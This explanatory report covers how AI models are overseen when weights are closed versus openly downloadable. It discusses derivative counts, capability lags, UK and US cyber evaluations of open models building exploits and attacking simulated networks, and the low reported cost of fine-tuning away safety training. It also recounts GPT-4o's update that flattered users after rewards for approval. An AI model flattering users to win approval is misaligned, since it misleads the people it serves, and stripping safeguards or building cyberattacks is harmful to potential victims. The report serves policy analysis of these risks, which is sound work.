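# Overseeing and testing AI models: a few frontier developers versus millions of open and fine-tuned models

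## What separates a concentrated frontier from a long tail of models?

Oversight of AI models covers the tests that developers and outside evaluators run before a release, the monitoring of how people use a model afterwards, and the rules that governments set for both. Most of its methods were developed around the frontier developers. These are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest capability of the time and mostly run their best ones on their own servers. The long tail is the very large number of models outside these companies' control, most of them with few users, which anyone can download, alter and run in private. One website alone hosts more than two million.

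### Weights and who holds them

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT consists mainly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives useful answers, and they hold what it has learned. OpenAI published one such model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run at 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The resulting model has about 117 billion weights, stored in a file of about 65 gigabytes. It fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Training such a model is expensive, but copying the file costs almost nothing.

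The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and runs the model on its own machines. Users send it questions through an app or an API, which lets other software send the requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides access more finely, into seven levels that range from models outsiders cannot reach at all to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use without restriction. Anthropic's Claude 4 is a closed model available through an API, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight.

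People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Open-source software comes with its code and a permissive licence, whereas most developers of open-weight models withhold the training code and data, and some restrict how the models can be used. The distinction matters less for oversight, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model. Licence terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

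A model released to a limited group can also spread beyond it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023).

### How one model becomes many

Most people who make a large model don't train it from scratch. They start from an existing one, called the base model, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a comparatively small dataset. A team might fine-tune a general model on texts in a minority language, or on medical notes so that it drafts them in the form doctors expect. The result is called a derivative. Derivatives can also be made by merging two models or by compressing one, for instance by storing each weight less precisely so that the model takes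 up less space and runs on cheaper hardware. A base model and all the models derived from it form a model family.

Makers of derivatives usually publish them on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The best known, Hugging Face, reports that it grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). The site counts each model's downloads and shows which models served as the base for others, so studies of open models, such as *The ATOM Report* (2026), start from its data. However, download counts don't show what people do with a model after downloading it.

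Developers can use several safeguards against harmful use. They can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, filter questions and answers, and close the accounts of users who keep trying. People can use a closed model only with the developer's safeguards in place. Someone who has the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the filter, and has no account for the developer to close.

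An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions. In red-teaming, people try every means they can think of to make the model misbehave. Open-weight models can also undergo tampering evaluations, in which testers modify the model as an attacker would and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing it.

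### Two situations, and how they connect

In a purely concentrated frontier, a few companies hold all the weights. Every user's questions pass through their machines, and a regulator can write to each company for information. In a pure long tail, an unknown number of people hold copies, and none of them needs to tell the original developer anything. A hospital might run a model on its own computers so that patients' records never leave the building. A hobbyist might merge two models into one that writes stories and post the result, and a fraudster might use another to write messages to victims.

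The distinction is less sharp in practice. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API without seeing the weights. The largest open models need so much computing power that few people can run them at home. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, conclude that misuse of the very largest open-weight models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors. Other users can go to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines for customers and can see their requests much as a closed developer can. Models in the long tail also differ widely in size. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

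The two situations also coexist and are linked, since a small group of developers makes the base models for much of the long tail. Qwen, the model series of the Chinese company Alibaba, is the base of 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the site's August 2026 report as quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models account for another 82,506. An account named Unsloth ranks third. It publishes compressed and ready-to-tune versions of models, many of them built on Qwen, so the real concentration is higher than the ranking suggests. Alibaba reports more than 300,000 derivatives from over 460 released models, according to a company statement cited by Fortune (2026). That is about twice the Hugging Face number, which covers only one site, though Alibaba also has reasons to count generously.

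Because of this dependence, a developer's choice before release, such as leaving hazardous material out of the training data, can carry over into thousands of derivatives that nobody will test individually. Flaws carry over just as easily. Tse and colleagues warn of failures that appear in many applications at once because they share a base model. The developer can publish a repaired version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it.

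### What oversight relies on

Tse and colleagues built their framework by reviewing earlier safety protocols, written for frontier models in general, and noting where each one failed for open-weight models. Many relied on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. In practice, it matters just as much that someone is accountable and that someone pays for the tests.

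| What oversight relies on | A few developers serving closed models | Many people holding open weights |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of identifiable parties | A handful of well-known companies | The base model's developer is usually easy to name; most people who hold or change copies are not |
| Sight of how people use the model | Requests cross the developer's own servers | Nobody has a central view; hubs count downloads, not uses |
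| Power to change or withdraw the model | One change reaches every user | A hub can remove a file, but existing copies keep working |
| Money to pay for testing | Companies that can afford frontier training can afford extensive tests | Large base-model developers can pay; a hobbyist who posts a derivative usually cannot |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an open-weight model often passes through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several countries. Any participant can introduce harmful behaviour along the way, and it is hard to identify afterwards who was responsible. Because borders add to this problem, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

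Closed developers see less of how their models are used than the table might suggest. They can read requests and look for patterns of abuse, but Tse and colleagues call their view of actual downstream use narrow. A company whose model is built into another firm's product may know little about the people using it. Developers also may not intervene even when they can. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says only that closed developers can "in theory" restrict or block access when somebody misuses a model.

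Open weights partly make up for the lack of money for testing, because independent researchers can examine the model's internals and check the developer's claims, which an API seldom allows. Bengio and colleagues think this makes someone more likely to find a harmful flaw, but doesn't guarantee it. Most of these volunteers, however, start only after the weights are released.

### A recall that worked and one that could not

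Casper and colleagues show why the power to withdraw a model matters by comparing two models from the same company. The closed one is GPT-4o, which ran in ChatGPT. OpenAI began rolling out an update to it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed. Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI softened the effect by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn update "overly flattering or agreeable".

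The tests before launch had missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and relied on the positive results. Its early explanation was that several changes that had each looked useful alone had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. This is the company's own account. OpenAI was able to limit the damage because it could monitor the model in use and withdraw the update.

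OpenAI could have done neither with gpt-oss-120b. According to the model card, once the weights are out, determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. If the same flattery had appeared in this model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch. Hugging Face could have removed the original, and Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to casual misusers. But copies on private disks and any derivatives would have kept working.

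The pair shows only who can still act when a fault is found, not which model is more dangerous. Running your own copy of a model also has an advantage, because the developer can't install a faulty update on it.

### What the early proposals assumed

The first detailed plans for regulating frontier AI depended on these conditions. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for the most capable models, reporting duties that would let regulators see how companies develop them, and possibly licences. They wanted developers to be able to roll back a model at short notice, for example by not releasing its weights until that appeared safe enough. They listed as an uncertainty their assumption that highly capable models would continue to require large resources to develop. If "millions of actors rather than a handful" could create such models, they wrote, regulators might have to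 put more effort into overseeing how models are used and protecting against dangerous uses.

That assumption has held up fairly well for training. Bengio and colleagues still put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. But strong models spread widely anyway because companies that could afford to train them gave them away, a route the 2023 paper had also described. Casper recalled in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that at the end of 2024, "frontier" still meant a small number of closed models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta's Llama perhaps a distant fourth. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and for the rest of that year another powerful open-weight model followed every few weeks.

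## How many open models are there, and how close are the best to the frontier?

By August 2026 Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public model repositories. Hardly anyone had downloaded most of them, and only a few were within half a year of the best closed models. The number of models to examine therefore depends on the purpose of oversight. Examining every model would mean examining millions, while examining only the ones people download would mean tens of thousands. Someone worried only about the most dangerous capabilities can start with the main releases of a few developers.

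### Counting models

The figure of 2.96 million comes from Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, published on 14 August, and the analyst firm theCUBE Research repeats the report's counts. The total was 2.43 million about seven months earlier, so it grew by 22 per cent, or about 2,500 new repositories a day. Between 180 and 210 of each day's new repositories belong to the Qwen family, according to a passage from the report that Constellation Research quotes. Qwen derivatives make up about a twentieth of the site and outnumber repositories built on Meta's Llama by 4.7 to one.

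A repository is a folder of files with a web page attached, so the number of repositories isn't quite the number of models. Someone who compresses one model to six different sizes may post six repositories, and many others hold student exercises or unsuccessful experiments. The count also leaves out models that people keep on their own disks or post elsewhere. It therefore overstates the number of distinct models and understates the number in existence, and nobody knows by how much.

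*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from each other. The study built family trees from the information on the models' pages and compared relatives using methods from evolutionary biology. Members of a family resembled each other, but two models made from the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child, because people change models fast and in similar directions. Licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, often in breach of the parent's terms. Documentation got shorter, and more of it came from templates. This weakens any plan to oversee derivatives through their documentation, which gets worse the further a model is from the developer who did the testing.

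### Which models people download

In the August report, 85.6 per cent of repositories have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 per cent, about 44,000 repositories, account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. An overseer could ignore the other 2.9 million repositories and still cover nearly every download.

Downloads are also very unequal among the popular models. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the top 200 models accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* analysed a sample in which the top ten models accounted for 24.8 per cent and the top 500 for 79.1 per cent.

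The two Hugging Face reports disagree, though, about what share of models are rarely downloaded. In March, "approximately half" had fewer than 200 downloads, compared with 85.6 per cent in August. New uploads can't explain the increase. Half of the 2.43 million repositories that existed at the start of the year is about 1.2 million, so even if all of the half-million added since had fewer than 200 downloads, the total would be only about 1.75 million. The August percentage implies 2.5 million. The company must have counted differently in the two reports, so the general finding that downloads are extremely concentrated is more reliable than either percentage.

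Most of the most-downloaded models are not the kind that safety testers worry about. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion, such as gpt-oss-120b, for about 1 per cent. Many of the small ones are embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with a similar meaning. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to a summary of the August report by news.baeke.info (2026). It doesn't generate text, so it can't write a phishing email or a computer virus. In Friedman's sample, models that generate text accounted for 17.6 per cent of downloads, and only one was in the top ten.

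New and powerful models get attention rather than downloads. Hugging Face compared the 25 repositories its users had "liked" most with the 25 most downloaded, and only one was on both lists. No model from 2026 was on the download list, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. A testing programme that worked down the download ranking would spend its first months on old, small and mostly harmless models.

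Download histories are more useful for showing whose models people build on. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues assembled weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 for 851,000 models, 2.2 billion downloads in all. They found that the share of the big American companies had fallen sharply, while unaffiliated developers, community groups and, by 2025, Chinese companies had gained share. They also describe new intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's base models, much as Unsloth does. According to *The ATOM Report*, Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads in August 2025, and the gap later grew beyond 400 million.

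In 2026 the lead widened further. Fortune reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's so far that year. Most American releases with more than 100 billion weights now build on Chinese models, according to news.baeke.info. Evaluators in Washington or London who test the base models behind the millions of fine-tuned models will therefore mostly be testing models from companies in China.

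### What a download measures

Hugging Face's download counter records that a computer fetched a file. Friedman notes that it doesn't measure how often anyone runs the model afterwards, how much text the model processes or how much computing power that takes. Using downloads to estimate use produces large errors that don't cancel out.

Automated systems inflate the download counts of small models. A company's software may download the same embedding model every time a server starts, hundreds of times a day, without any person deciding to use it. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone drew about 70 per cent as many downloads in those seven months as Longpre and colleagues recorded for 851,000 models over five years. Growth in human users can hardly account for that. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now add to the traffic. Hugging Face's post announcing the August report, which traeai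 reproduces, called them "a major force" on its site.

For large models, by contrast, Hugging Face's download counts understate use. An organisation can download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, and an inference provider can download it once and serve it to millions of people. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that one such provider, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. That is twice the volume that passed through OpenAI's API at the end of March.

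The largest models' 1 per cent share thus probably understates by a wide margin how much people use them. Dangerous capabilities would appear first in these models.

### How to measure a capability lag

Only a few open-weight models compete with the best closed ones. Researchers usually express the gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A lag in months is easy to understand, but the estimate depends on several choices about how to measure it.

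Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since the start of the year. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between those two dates. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

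To test whether a gap was significant, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). Its uncertainty range, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes even the score of GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Epoch AI's rule resolves such uncertainty in the open model's favour. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows from four months to six.

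The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a strong new open model reduces it. At their own releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so on this measure there is no clear trend since 2024.

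When closed models improve in a jump, the best open model may be only a few months behind and still be unable to do what the leaders do. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the open-weight GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai, to a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, as both scored 51. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60.

Comparisons over several years are even harder. Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to measure all models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. On tests made for 2026, models from 2023 all score near the bottom, and their order is mostly noise. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* handles this by comparing models on one benchmark at a time. It sets thresholds at every five percentage points and records when the first closed model and the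 first open model crossed each one. This method can also use older tests, but someone has to judge in each case whether a model missing from the results would have crossed the threshold earlier.

### The UK's cyber tests

General indices are a poor measure of danger because they mix school mathematics with coding and general knowledge. The most detailed measurements of a dangerous capability are for cyberattacks, and they come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

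The first part had 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program or working out what a piece of compiled code does. Eighteen were within reach of a technically minded beginner, 25 suited someone with one to three years' experience in security, 19 needed three to ten years and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

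The second part tested whether a model could combine such skills in sequence. AISI's experts built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers in four sections and a chain of 32 steps from first access to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get even as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best closed model for cyberattacks when it came out.

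From these results, AISI estimates the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing is based on few models, and AISI has not published the 2025 tests in the same detail. AISI gives less weight to the network attack than to the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The testers did no special tuning to improve the open models' performance, so they may have slightly underestimated these models.

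The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI (2026) also found that its cyber capabilities matched those of Opus 4.6, but that its overall capabilities were closer to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This put the model four months behind in cyber capabilities and six months behind overall. The two governments reached the same cyber result using their own sets of tests, which makes it more credible than either finding would be alone.

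### Kimi K3: three months behind, and far behind

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available through its API on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together. They published preliminary results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a selection of their usual evaluations, and their overall estimate of its cyber capability rests on a single benchmark.

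That benchmark, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks, each built on a real security flaw in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is given the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack in stages. It must first crash the program, then read and write its memory, then take control of what it does. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The gap was widest at the last stage, which the leading models reached in an average of 20 tasks and Kimi K3 reached in none.

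On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's average understates the risk, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has been given access. They added that their simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the goal. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do.

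By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released, but it scored less than half as much as the leading models at writing exploits. Both results are possible because closed models had just made an unusually large jump. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest gains in cyber capability that AISI had ever observed. In July, AISI warned that its 4-to-7-month estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump on the same schedule.

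### The autumn of 2026

The first sign came from Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that the model can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had been the first to do about five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous, so its claim alone would be weak evidence. But CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, on 17 September. And in an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

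Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3 slightly lower than Anthropic does. On a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index, the model scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and October's leading models scored 171. Barry derives the lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* from these scores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The estimate looks worse for open models than AISI's, but much of the difference comes from timing. Cloutier and colleagues were already writing about GLM-5.3 on 21 August, when GPT-5.4 was five and a half months old. The rest of the lag built up afterwards, while no successor to GLM-5.3 had been released.

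Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and whose weights it published in November, went further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old one. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details. The first network had up-to-date antivirus software on every machine. Kimi completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On the second, the attacker started outside the network with no password and only a vulnerable website to target. Kimi completed the attack once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 reached step 21 at best.

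With only ten attempts per model, differences this small mean little, and AISI calls the two models comparable. The testers also didn't check how well Kimi K3.1 Pro writes exploits, its predecessor's weakest skill. Still, the result resolves the question AISI left open in July, at least for attacks on networks. The spring jump did reach open weights, about four and a half months after Mythos 5 by Faisal's count. AISI considers the gap to have "broadly held", even though the capability that anyone can download rose a great deal.

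| Who measured, and when | What they tested | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | The best on each day | 4 months; 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
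| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months when the weights came out, 3 by December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4½ months |

Whatever testers find in a closed model today will probably appear about half a year later in an open model that nobody can withdraw. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in December, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, so the most recent progress in open models depends heavily on a few Chinese developers. If they stopped publishing weights, the lag would roughly double at once.

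### Is the real gap wider?

Several researchers suspect that the usual estimates make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, partly because developers can prepare for public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers have never seen, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise their public scores. DeepSeek V4-Pro may be an example. AISI found it five months behind on narrow cyber tasks, while CAISI, according to FutureSearch, put it eight months behind overall. But AISI's tasks aren't a standard public benchmark either, so the two estimates may differ because they cover different subjects, not because of whether the questions were secret.

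Open models may also be weaker on long tasks. In July GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short exercises and almost seven on the long network attack. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

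On other measurements of long tasks, open models lag by about the usual amount. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that, at any given moment, closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so this gap amounts to a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but a study of attack tasks that 4o4-ai summarises found a similar lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. AISI's December tests also used long tasks, on networks that no developer could have practised on, and the best open model kept up with a closed one from the summer. The evidence that open models are especially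 weak on long tasks was reasonable in July but is weaker now.

The gap to the very best models is larger. The third of AISI's new networks had no planted route to the goal, and a security review had found no known way in. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed in all 12 attempts, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, by Faisal's account, solved it in every run they completed. That is a difference in kind, since a properly secured network is safe from Kimi K3.1 Pro but not from GPT-6 Astra.

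Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results, and Raschka counts only those that the public can use. Both say that developers may have had stronger models earlier. The delay before public release is sometimes visible and short. For example, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October. Anthropic let only chosen organisations use Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses first. The lag must be longer than every figure in the table if it is counted from the day a capability first exists inside a company, but nobody outside can tell by how much.

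### The dispute over distillation

One explanation for how open models keep up is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a strong model many questions, collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and fine-tunes a weaker model to answer the same way. This is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers. Distillation is also a normal technique. When DeepSeek published R1, it also released six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, which it had trained on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1.

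The dispute is about doing this to a competitor without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but conceded that R1's base model had been trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Only the accusing company can see the logs behind such a claim, and it has a commercial reason to make the accusation.

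Even if the accusations are accurate, they don't show how much the copying helped. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, fewer than the number of samples DeepSeek used for its own small models. Epoch AI's data suggest more strongly that something reduces the computation needed to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and that training GPT-5, from the previous August, took 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi scored within two points of GPT-5 on the capabilities index with about a tenth of the computation. However, Epoch AI labels the number for GPT-5 speculative, and five months of better training methods, many of them published openly, would also have reduced the computation needed.

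Whether closed developers can lengthen the lag themselves depends on how much open models rely on distillation. Blocking suspicious accounts and hiding a model's reasoning should slow open models down if they depend on distillation, but not if they mostly depend on skilled researchers and published methods. Mythos Preview comes close to a natural experiment because Anthropic never offered it to the general public, so outsiders had little chance to copy its answers. GLM-5.3 could still do similar work within about five months. That doesn't rule out distillation, because GLM-5.3's developers could have learned from GPT-5.5 instead, which was almost as capable and which OpenAI released to paying customers in the same month as Mythos Preview.

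## What does it cost to modify a model, and do earlier safety tests still hold?

Fine-tuning a large open-weight model can cost as little as ten dollars in computing time. In 2026, removing the safeguards from leading open models reportedly cost about $1,200 or less. Testing whether a base model refuses harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to whether modified versions will. Tests of the base model's knowledge and abilities hold up better, as long as later training has not added to either.

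### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The training software compares the model's output with the desired answer, calculates how much each weight contributed to the difference, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Each adjustment is called a step and is usually based on a batch of examples.

Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added numbers. Most weights sit in large tables, or matrices, and one with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights. For a matrix of that size, the software learns two thin matrices, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192, and adds their product to the original. The product is as large as the original matrix but depends on only 262,144 trained numbers, or 0.4 per cent of 67 million. The 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows more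 complicated changes. People can share the trained numbers as a small separate file, called an adapter, or merge them into the model.

### The arithmetic of a small job

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion weights and a dataset of 10 million tokens, which is roughly a hundred books, this gives

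6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

An Nvidia H200 chip can in theory perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves around 40 per cent of that. The job would take one chip about 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours, and would cost about $10 at an early-2026 rental price of $3.50 an hour. Low-rank fine-tuning is cheaper because it skips calculating corrections for the frozen weights, which saves about a third of the operations.

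The $10 estimate leaves out several things, starting with memory. The weights take 140 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an H200. Full fine-tuning also has to store corrections and running averages for every weight, which brings the total to more than a terabyte, so it needs about eight of these chips. Using eight chips raises the hourly bill but shortens the job. Low-rank fine-tuning avoids most of the extra storage, which is the main reason people use it.

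Data, skill and failed runs can cost more than the successful run. Someone has to collect the examples and find settings that work, and forty attempts at $10 each come to $400. In early 2026, one person spent $650 on rented chips for their first project with the weights of Kimi K2.5, a much larger model. They estimated that repeating it with the finished code would have cost at most $150.

Even with these extras, fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training. Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 1.5 million times as many as in the example. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this leaves a gap in European law, because the modifications that matter most for safety use too little compute to trigger legal duties for the modifier. The EU's indicative threshold for those duties is a third of the original model's training compute.

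### What it costs to remove safeguards

The best-known prices date from 2023. Gomes reports that researchers compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that another team undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B for under $200.

Two newer prices are for models near the frontier. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation in which researchers fine-tuned away the safeguards of Kimi K2.5 with less than $500 of compute. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, gives a price of about $1,200 for that model. Both figures are second-hand and rough. They suggest that the price has risen since 2023, probably because the models worth attacking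 are larger, but an individual could still afford it.

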